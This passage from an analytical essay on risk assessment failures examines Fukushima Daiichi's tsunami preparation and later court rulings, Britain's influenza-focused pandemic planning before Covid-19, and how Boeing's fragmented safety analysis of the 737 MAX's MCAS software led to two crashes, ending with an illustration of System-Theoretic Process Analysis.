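NAIIC also suspected that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment in Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, and perhaps caused a small leak of cooling water. If so, keeping the tsunami out would not necessarily have saved the reactor. Later evidence mostly suggests otherwise. The NRA, the regulator Japan set up in 2012, examined when equipment lost voltage and concluded that flooding had disabled one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. The IAEA found no sign that the earthquake had affected the plant's main safety features.

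Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. This is the weakest part of NAIIC's argument, because TEPCO's civil engineers did question the decision and other Japanese companies protected their plants better. In the United States, before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers wrote memos that had no effect.

### What the courts decided

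Japanese courts have also disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers should have acted on the 2002 assessment. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence. It did not think the assessment reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors. A higher court upheld the acquittals in 2023, as did the Supreme Court in March 2025.

In July 2022, in a case brought by TEPCO's shareholders, the same district court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. These judges found the assessment reliable enough to require action and thought waterproofing the buildings would probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because it did not accept that the executives could have foreseen the tsunami.

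The acquittals do not directly contradict NAIIC's findings. A criminal court had to decide whether individuals were guilty beyond reasonable doubt for failing to shut the plant, whereas NAIIC asked whether the company and its regulators should have acted. But the 2022 and 2025 judgments in the shareholders' case do conflict with each other, and NAIIC and the High Court disagree about how much warning TEPCO had.

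In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees seeking compensation, because an order to protect the plant would not have prevented the accident. The court reasoned that engineers would have built a seawall to fit the estimated tsunami, and the real one was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the state could also have required watertight buildings. His argument seems stronger as engineering, since a seawall depends much more than a watertight building on a correct prediction of where the wave will arrive.

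### Onagawa, Tokai and Fukushima Daini

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its main buildings stood 14.8 metres above the sea, on ground that sank by about a metre during the earthquake. When the company planned the plant in the late 1960s, it estimated that the highest tsunami would be only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, is usually credited with deciding to build much higher, partly because he remembered accounts of the tsunami of 869. TEPCO, by contrast, lowered the Fukushima Daiichi site by cutting away ground that originally stood about 35 metres above the sea.

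Onagawa's margin was still less than a metre. One of its five outside power lines survived the earthquake, which helped a great deal. Seawater entered the basement of one reactor building through a tide gauge opening and disabled two generators.

At the Tokai Daini plant, further south, the Japan Atomic Power Company had built a new 6.1-metre wall around its seawater pumps in response to a tsunami estimate that the local prefecture published in 2007. The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres, which would have topped the old 4.9-metre wall. Workers hadn't finished sealing one section, so water put one of the three generators out of action. The other two kept the reactor cool while the plant had no power from the grid.

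Both companies were lucky as well as careful. The wave at Tokai was far lower than the one at Fukushima Daiichi, and a slightly higher wave at Onagawa could have done much more damage. People also remember Hirai's caution because it proved useful. Other engineers may have insisted on expensive safety margins that no flood ever tested, and hardly anyone remembers them.

TEPCO's other plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, also survived. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, part of the government Investigation Committee's 2012 final report, compares the response at the two plants. At Daini, crews generally checked that an alternative water supply worked before switching to it. At Daiichi, operators worried about a cooling pump in Unit 3 and turned it off before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor then received no water for more than six hours.

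The comparison is a little unfair because Daini still had outside power for lighting, instruments and pumps. NAIIC thought that nobody at Daiichi could have changed the course of events once the power was gone, given how little training and preparation they had. The government's committee thought Daiichi's crews had missed chances to cool the fuel earlier, but could not say whether taking them would have prevented the explosions that later wrecked the reactor buildings.

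### European stress tests

European governments responded to Fukushima by having their nuclear plants assessed on paper. In 2011 and 2012, operators in 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine, examined how each plant would cope with earthquakes, floods and other extreme natural events. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries then checked the regulators' reports.

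One part of the exercise required operators to assume, without predicting a cause, that the plant had lost the grid, then its ordinary backup generators, then any remaining source of power, however unlikely this seemed. For each step, they calculated how long the crew would have before the fuel was damaged. They made a similar calculation for the loss of cooling water. Experts who disagreed about whether tsunamis or fires were the greater danger could still agree that a plant with only an hour before fuel damage had a problem.

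In October 2012 the European Commission reported that nearly every plant needed improvements, at an estimated total cost of 10 to 25 billion euros. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or their main source of cooling. The tests revealed weaknesses that regulators had missed or tolerated during decades of ordinary licensing.

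They were less thorough in other respects. They consisted mostly of document reviews and left out plans for evacuating the public. Each country decided which improvements to make and when, and some were still completing them almost a decade later. The reviewers also recommended preparing for natural hazards expected about once in 10,000 years. That is a sensible standard, but analysts have to extrapolate from much shorter flood records. TEPCO extrapolated too little when it set its design height of 3.1 metres.

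### Equipment that assumes no particular cause

Portable pumps and generators can help after an accident that nobody predicted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to explosions or fire, including by having portable equipment for cooling the fuel. NAIIC believed that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the Japanese regulator had passed these measures, known as B.5.b, on to TEPCO and the company had adopted them. This is plausible, but would have depended on where TEPCO kept the equipment. The tsunami carried off vehicles and heavy machinery at the site, and might also have carried off a portable pump parked beside them.

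After Fukushima the American nuclear industry developed a broader programme called FLEX, and in 2012 the NRC ordered plants to have such measures. A plant first relies on its installed equipment, mainly batteries and steam-driven pumps. Crews then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site. Each plant has at least one more set of these than it has reactors, and crews practise connecting them. Further equipment can arrive within about 24 hours from centres in Memphis and Phoenix.

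FLEX still relies on some assumptions about the cause. The batteries have to survive long enough for workers to fetch the portable generators. At Fukushima Unit 1, the batteries failed within minutes and damage to the fuel began about three hours later, far too soon for help to arrive from another state. The switchgear also has to stay dry, unless workers can connect a generator somewhere else.

The FLEX equipment has never had a full test. In August 2020 a violent windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid, but its ordinary diesel generators worked. NRC analysts estimated that the event had about an 8 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage. They took the FLEX equipment into account, so the estimate partly depends on their judgement of how reliably a crew would connect it in an emergency.

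A portable generator also has to survive the disaster that disables the fixed ones. After Fukushima, the NRC asked American plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards, and some found that floods could be higher than their designers had assumed. NRC staff proposed a general rule that FLEX equipment must withstand earthquakes and floods as severe as the new estimates. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and deal with the new estimates plant by plant. If a plant keeps its portable generators in a building designed only for the old flood height, one flood could still disable both the portable and the fixed generators.

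## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

In 2019 the British government's confidential assessment of national dangers estimated that a severe influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people in the United Kingdom. It estimated 200 deaths from an outbreak of any other new disease. By June 2023 Covid-19, a coronavirus disease, had killed more than 225,000 people in the country. Unlike TEPCO, which had prepared for too small a wave, British planners had prepared for more deaths than Covid-19 caused, but they had expected influenza rather than a coronavirus.

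Heather Hallett, a former appeal court judge, chairs the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. In her first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), she concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### One worst case for each risk

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the national risk assessment. Its staff grouped similar dangers and gave each group a single "reasonable worst case scenario", meaning a challenging but plausible version of the event. Each scenario had a government department responsible for it. Assessors rated each scenario's likelihood and impact on five-point scales and plotted the result on a grid. In 2014 and 2016 they left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

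Two of the scenarios concerned infectious disease in humans.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: ill | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Other new disease: ill | Other new disease: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The influenza figures come from multiplying the number of people who fall ill by the share who die. In the 2014 scenario, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), up to 2.5 per cent of people with symptoms die. That gives up to 750,000 deaths if 30 million people fall ill and up to 820,000 if 32.8 million do. The higher figure in 2019 therefore seems to reflect a larger population rather than new knowledge about influenza.

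The health department based the other scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected 8,096 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, including four in Britain. SARS killed about one patient in ten, as the scenario assumed, but it did not spread easily. The department's expert committee had called another such outbreak likely and warned that it could not estimate anything beyond that. The assessment had no scenario for a non-influenza disease that spread as widely as influenza, so neither scenario covered Covid-19.

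Officials' summaries could also mislead. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The two numbers describe different events. The 3 per cent came from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. The 1918 pandemic killed 228,000 people in Britain, and the other two killed roughly 5,000 and 37,500. A busy minister could easily have read the note as a 3 per cent annual chance of 750,000 deaths.

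### A strategy built on influenza

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick with stockpiled antiviral drugs, keeping services running and vaccinating people once a vaccine was ready. The worst-case figure of 750,000 deaths excluded any effect of the government's response. Hallett criticises planners for treating illness and death on this scale as inevitable instead of considering how to suppress the disease.

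The assumption was fairly sensible for influenza. One infected person typically infects the next within about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate contacts. With Covid-19 the interval is nearer five days, so tracing had a better chance of working, although people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. At first there was also no vaccine and no drug known to work. Isolating people was therefore more useful than it would have been against influenza, but Britain had no system that could test and trace on a large scale.

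Planners had not prepared for the economic effects of such measures either. They expected up to 20 per cent of staff to be absent for two or three weeks at the peak, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), a page from the 2016 assessment. In March 2020 the government instead told most people to stay at home, and restrictions of varying severity lasted well into 2021. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, told the Inquiry that it planned only for financial and economic emergencies in which it was the lead department. Hallett notes that the Treasury had no economic strategy for a pandemic. The government's spending in response to Covid-19 is likely to exceed £376 billion.

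Some of the planners' own papers recommended more flexibility. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, worried in 2010 that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Pages of the 2011 strategy released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) acknowledge this confusion and call for plans that can adapt to a wide range of scenarios. This advice was written nine years before Covid-19, so it was not hindsight. But it was general, and the scenario beside it gave planners specific numbers.

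According to risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, the health department also had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked the government for it, she received only one health agency's interim plan from 2003 and an internal document from 2014 on MERS, a related disease. She doubts that a national plan ever existed. Anyone who relied on the assessments would have thought the country was ready for a coronavirus.

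### Many bodies and no one in charge

Hallett reproduces what became known as the "spaghetti diagrams" of the organisations involved in pandemic planning. She names nine main scientific advisory groups. Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, had at least nine specialist teams supporting its preparedness work. Two boards did overlapping work on pandemic influenza. One, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, involved 14 government departments.

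A separate programme dealt with rare and dangerous infections such as SARS and Ebola. Nobody gave enough thought to whether its methods could help control a pandemic. Emma Reed, the health department official who co-chaired the readiness board from February 2018, was responsible for health protection as well as pandemic preparedness. She told the Inquiry, "There was no discussion with me about track and trace," and nobody had discussed quarantine with her either.

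Local organisations were also poorly aligned. The forums that coordinate the emergency services follow police area boundaries, while the partnerships for health emergencies follow health service boundaries. Local directors of public health co-chaired the health partnerships but did not routinely sit on the wider forums, because they had not been invited.

A committee of ministers was supposed to oversee this planning, but it last met in February 2017, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019. After that, no group of ministers looked at civil emergencies across departments. The health department led on pandemics, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated the work but could not give departments orders.

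### The effects of the response

Assigning each risk to one department made it harder to plan for interacting risks. Hallett found that the assessments did not properly account for a "domino effect", in which a pandemic and the response to it cause further emergencies. The health department could see the case for medical checks at the border, for example, but the Home Office would have had to set them up. The health department could also ask people to stay at home, but only the Treasury could replace their wages.

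Planners needed to consider freeing hospital beds together with protecting care homes, because a reasonable measure in one place can create a danger in another. Plans for a severe pandemic involved discharging patients to free beds, and during an exercise in 2016 local officials questioned whether social care could cope with them. In March and April 2020 hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test. Public Health England later linked fewer than 2 per cent of care-home outbreaks to these discharges, but the true share was probably higher because so few people had been tested.

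### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 British health officials held Exercise Alice, a discussion of how England would handle an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. The year before, a traveller had brought the disease to South Korea, where 186 people caught it and 38 died. Participants asked for a study of the South Korean outbreak and for a paper comparing quarantine with letting contacts monitor themselves. Although some officials had raised the question of quarantine, it apparently did not reach Reed when she took over pandemic preparedness two years later.

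Exercise Alice was limited because it concerned an outbreak of a disease that does not spread easily. It covered some of the right questions, but not how to test or isolate hundreds of thousands of people.

Exercise Cygnus was much larger, with about 950 people responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. According to the UK Government's *Annex B*, the official report on the exercise, participants included local emergency planners, health bodies from all four UK nations and other government departments. The report concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons.

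By June 2020 officials had fully dealt with only eight of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus. From late 2018 they had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without an agreement, and the readiness board went about a year without meeting. Ministers later argued that this work had also helped prepare for a pandemic by teaching officials more about the supply of medicines. That is plausible, but the work did not provide the extra social care capacity that Cygnus had shown was needed.

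Hallett found that no exercise before Covid-19 had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, the measures that later mattered most. Acting on every lesson from Cygnus would have improved hospital and local planning but still left large gaps. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, and the report on Alice became public only in 2021, so outsiders had little chance to point out what was missing.

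### Groupthink

Hallett also found that "groupthink" often undermined expert advice. Advisers had too little freedom to express dissenting views, and nobody outside the system regularly challenged them. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to question it.

Sally Davies, chief medical officer for England from 2011 to 2019, had made a similar criticism in December 2020. She told MPs that the country's infectious disease experts had not really believed that SARS, or anything like it, would get from Asia to Britain, and she called this a form of British exceptionalism.

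Hallett's diagnosis of groupthink is plausible but hard to test, since any agreement that turns out to be wrong can look like groupthink afterwards. Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Her objection is stronger against the assumption that a coronavirus outbreak would stay small, because the good reasons scientists had for ranking influenza first did not support it.

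### In defence of the planners

Influenza had caused repeated pandemics in the twentieth century, and no coronavirus was known to have caused one. A planner in 2016 with money for one disease would have been right to choose influenza. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government could plan for everything. Her approach was to build capabilities for the main scenarios and adapt them when something else happened. She said the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to develop many pandemic scenarios.

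Some of the preparations could be adapted to Covid-19. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. The influenza modelling group advised on Covid-19. The stockpile of protective equipment supplied masks and gloves in the early weeks. Advisers had recommended in 2019 that gowns be added, but the stockpile had none. British public money had also helped scientists at Oxford develop an experimental vaccine against MERS, another coronavirus, and they used the same technique for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19.

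Other rich countries with different arrangements also struggled, which makes it hard to blame the disaster mainly on the number of British committees. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second. The United States had recorded more than a million Covid-19 deaths by mid-2022, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had very few in the first two years. After adjusting for age and for deaths missing from official counts, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores did generally have lower excess mortality, though the United States was an exception.

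South Korea is a more useful comparison. After MERS, its government gave officials legal powers to trace contacts through phone and payment records and created a fast route for approving tests, and it used both early in 2020. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* presents similar test, trace and isolate measures as a way Britain could have avoided lockdown. That may be so, but South Korea had recently experienced a serious outbreak, while British officials had only discussed one in tabletop exercises. People may also accept intrusive tracing more readily after such an experience.

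Decisions made during the pandemic also mattered. The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Modelling cannot establish what would have happened, but ministers would still have had to decide when to lock down, whatever the preparedness plan.

### Red teams and a wider range of scenarios

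Hallett recommended that government regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for weaknesses in its plans and evidence. The choice of members matters, because genuine dissenters tend to help more than people assigned to dissent. A team of influenza specialists from outside the civil service might share most of the planners' assumptions.

The closest thing to a trial of outside review came in January 2021, when the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the national risk assessment since the assessments began in 2005. Within nine months the Academy had recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and relying less on likelihood, which is difficult to estimate. These criticisms were useful, but the reviewers already knew about Covid-19. Hine's concern in 2010 is better evidence that an outsider could have seen part of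 the problem in advance. It also shows that someone must be required to act on such criticism.

The government has since widened its assessments, adding more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases in the 2022 edition. However, the UK Government's *Health security risk assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025) still creates one reasonable worst case for each risk, the practice Hallett wanted the government to move away from.

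Hammond's point about capacity remains a difficulty. Scientists think about 750,000 undiscovered animal viruses could infect people, and nobody can write a plan for each. Planning by route of transmission is more practical because there are only a few routes: air, food and water, touch, insects, and blood or sex. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes a new response plan organised this way, starting with airborne disease.

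Varying only the route of transmission would not have been enough in 2020, because influenza and Covid-19 both spread through the air. The scenarios also need to vary in how fast the disease spreads, whether people are infectious before they have symptoms and whether a treatment exists. Five routes, with two possibilities for each of the other three features, would make 40 combinations (5 × 2 × 2 × 2). Planners could not run exercises for all of them, but exercises for a handful of very different ones would show which equipment and skills are useful in most.

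### Who should be in charge

Hallett wanted to abolish the system of lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them. A committee of senior ministers would oversee its work, and an independent body created by law would advise the government and consult local experts.

The first proposal would give someone the power to settle disputes between departments. The independent body could give ministers advice they might not want to hear, but could not make them follow it. Adding another body is also slightly at odds with Hallett's complaint that there were already too many organisations, so its value would depend on whether the government closed or merged some of the others, as she also asked.

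In July 2024, the UK Government announced a review of national resilience to consider her recommendations alongside other changes. In its formal reply in January 2025, the Government did not commit to creating the independent body. The health department has also continued to lead much of the work on pandemics, including the next national exercise.

### Exercise Pegasus and the strategy of 2026

Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise in British history and the first national one since Cygnus. Every government department and the devolved governments were due to take part, according to the announcement republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). The main sessions, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, dealt in turn with the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the harm.

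The organisers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The choice was sensible because participants could not simply repeat the plans for influenza or Covid-19. The exercise still covered only one disease, though the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) records the government's view that the lessons would apply to others.

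The Inquiry had asked for more, recommending that exercises run from the first outbreak to multiple waves over several years (quoted in Scottish Government, 2026). Three main sessions in six weeks could test how departments make decisions, but probably not what happens when staff are exhausted and public money is running short. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026.

Hallett also wanted a public report within three months of each exercise. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the report on Pegasus would appear the following winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The government can fairly reply that the exercise was not yet complete and that it was already using the interim findings, but local planners would have to wait more than a year after the October session for the full lessons.

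Some of those findings went into a new strategy, which the government published on 25 March 2026 to replace the one from 2011. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promises large-scale testing and tracing, bigger stockpiles of testing materials and a draft law for all types of pandemic. These measures address several gaps that Covid-19 exposed. But the government also states that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out operational roles and responsibilities. It aims to improve the country's capabilities gradually until 2030.

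Shortly after the strategy appeared, many health workers doubted that Britain was ready for another pandemic. In April 2026, as the Inquiry released its fourth report, on vaccines and treatments, IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic Than Before* reported a survey of 1,006 health service staff in which 69 per cent were not confident that the country could deal with another pandemic and none thought the service was very well prepared. A lawyer for bereaved families claimed that Britain was less able to make vaccines than at the start of Covid-19. Staff can judge shortages in their own hospitals, but their confidence is weak evidence about national readiness, since in 2019 many people at home and abroad were confident that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

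## The Boeing 737 MAX and hazard analysis of whole systems

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had analysed what would happen if such sensors failed, but its engineers, like the British pandemic planners, had relied on a single worst case, and they did not revise the analysis after adding the software.

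Lion Air Flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest technical account of how the aircraft was approved. The review's 28 members came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, from NASA and from the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on internal emails and interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgments about motives call for more caution than the documents it quotes.

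### What MCAS did and how it grew

In 2011 Boeing decided to modify the 737, first certified in 1967, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft. It did not think it had time to design a new one. The new engines were too big to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

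Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) says MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that without it the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules.

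The first version of MCAS worked only in tight turns at high speed. During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed when it was close to a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and to straight flight. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum distance MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees a second, the full movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack.

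Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

### One sensor and several alarms

The same sensor fed the stall warning and helped correct the airspeed and altitude readings. When it failed, the captain's control column began to shake, as it would before a real stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different readings. The crews were already dealing with this when they retracted the wing flaps and MCAS began to act.

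On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain corrected the nose-down movements more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea. A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But their maintenance report did not mention the shaking control column or how they had stopped the stabiliser, so the next crew did not benefit from their experience.

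Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian flight, and the crew did switch off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying very fast, partly because the engines were still near take-off power. The crew could now move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel, which they could not turn far enough. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

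The force needed to turn the wheel increases with speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the training syllabus did not specifically cover this, and the Boeing engineering simulator used by the review's members did not reproduce the force.

The sensor fault and MCAS were a fairly clear example of interacting risks. On the earlier 737, a false sensor reading gave the crew a confusing but usually manageable set of warnings. With a working sensor, MCAS made small corrections that most pilots would never have noticed. The crew had to struggle with MCAS over the stabiliser only when the two were combined, and the other alarms distracted them from recognising what was happening.

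### An assessment in pieces

When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires it to assess the changes and the "areas affected by the change". Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule left them out even though MCAS relied on their readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rule also cover areas that affect a change.

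Boeing's written safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which had only the high-speed settings. Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update the assessment. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

A separate Boeing analysis looked at combinations of failures across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered one sensor giving no reading while the other gave a false one. Boeing had already classed this combination as catastrophic, the highest category, so the engineers saw no need to revise the analysis when they added MCAS.

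That reasoning did not account for how much more often one sensor fails than both. Suppose each sensor gives a false or missing reading once in 100,000 flights. If the two fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 billion flights (100,000 × 100,000). If a single false reading can bring down the aircraft, the danger arises about 100,000 times as often, though its severity is still "catastrophic".

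People inside and outside Boeing also knew different things about MCAS.

| Who | What they had | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of Boeing's safety assessment | The high-speed version | The low-speed settings |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | The redesign, which he approved | Its use of one sensor and its ability to act repeatedly |
| FAA engineers | Fragments in several documents and briefings | One clear account of its inputs and limits |
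| The FAA board that assessed pilot training | Limited information | What an MCAS failure would mean for a crew |
| Airline pilots before the first crash | A manual that did not describe it | How it worked and how it could fail |

The FAA delegated much of the certification work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated that to the Boeing unit too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

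*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), treats the MAX as a case of gradual drift under competitive pressure, and mentions that FAA managers overruled their own engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documents cases of this, but they concern the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The FAA's engineers mostly did not know enough about MCAS to object to it.

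### Four seconds

The separate assessments all depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly notice and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise the movement and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The same assumption made repeated activation look harmless, because if pilots restored the trim every time, a tenth activation would be no worse than the first. The assumption also lowered the official severity of a false activation in normal flight to "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the rules require less protection against less severe failures.

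Boeing took its pilot response times from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The three-second figure dates from at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting either number, and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. Boeing did not fully test the workload of a crew facing a false MCAS activation together with the other effects of a failed sensor.

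Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience flying the previous 737. The first officer of the Ethiopian flight was a new pilot who had gone straight to the MAX.

### What nobody knew and what Boeing held back

No one at Boeing or the FAA seems to have worked out the full sequence of events before the first crash, though several people at Boeing knew about parts of it.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the typical reaction time as about four seconds, so it could regard this response as unusually slow. But the test took place before Boeing gave MCAS more authority at low speeds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, though no rule specifically required it to tell the FAA. In 2015 and 2016, employees raised concerns about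 MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and about repeated activation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and in some cases dismissed them.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. At a meeting in 2013, staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They preferred to treat it as part of the existing speed trim system.

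On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He described MCAS as operating "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". He may not have known about the redesign at the time. In messages to a colleague that November, he wrote that MCAS was active at low speed in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document.

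Boeing told the committee it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence, but argues that Boeing played down its importance. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Forkner was the only person prosecuted. His lawyers said the messages described a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

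Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities. That explanation fits the training decisions better than the engineering ones. Boeing's engineers considered MCAS familiar partly because a military tanker already had a version of it, though the tanker's version used two sensors. Their judgement was poor, but it could have been an honest mistake. A better method of analysis could not have ensured that someone told the FAA about the ten-second test.

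### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, whose distinction between reliability and safety was discussed in connection with Three Mile Island, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions during design. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when people or machines give commands that are wrong for the actual situation.

The table follows the method as Leveson and John Thomas set it out in their 2018 handbook, and applies it to MCAS.

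| Step | What analysts do | Applied to MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | List the outcomes to prevent | People die or the aircraft is destroyed |
| Hazards | Describe conditions that could lead to a loss | The aircraft descends and the pilots cannot raise its nose |
| Control structure | Draw who or what gives commands, and what information comes back | MCAS and the pilots both move the stabiliser; MCAS gets its information from one sensor |
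| Unsafe control actions | Ask when each command would create a hazard | MCAS pushes the nose down when the true angle is normal |
| Causal scenarios | Work out why this might happen | The sensor reads too high and MCAS does not check the other one |

To find unsafe control actions, analysts ask the same four questions about every command in the diagram.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
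|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | MCAS does nothing as the aircraft approaches a stall |
| It comes when it should not | MCAS pushes the nose down in normal flight |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again just after the pilots have corrected the trim |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | MCAS moves the stabiliser so far that pulling on the column no longer raises the nose |

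Analysts then ask the same questions about the pilots' commands. The pilots might not switch off the electric trim in time because they are busy with the stall warning and the conflicting airspeeds. They might also not recognise the problem, because the stabiliser keeps stopping and starting, unlike the continuous runaway they have practised. They may also never have heard of MCAS.

Each scenario suggests a design requirement. MCAS should compare both sensors, act only once for each real approach to a stall, and never overpower the control column. Pilots should know that it exists and practise recovering from its failure.

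This example is easy to write because we now know which sensor, command and alarms mattered. An analyst in 2016 would have had to pick them out from hundreds of other entries, and could have listed "faulty sensor" but still accepted Boeing's view that pilots would respond in four seconds. STPA would not have helped much if Boeing had applied it to Revision C and never repeated it.

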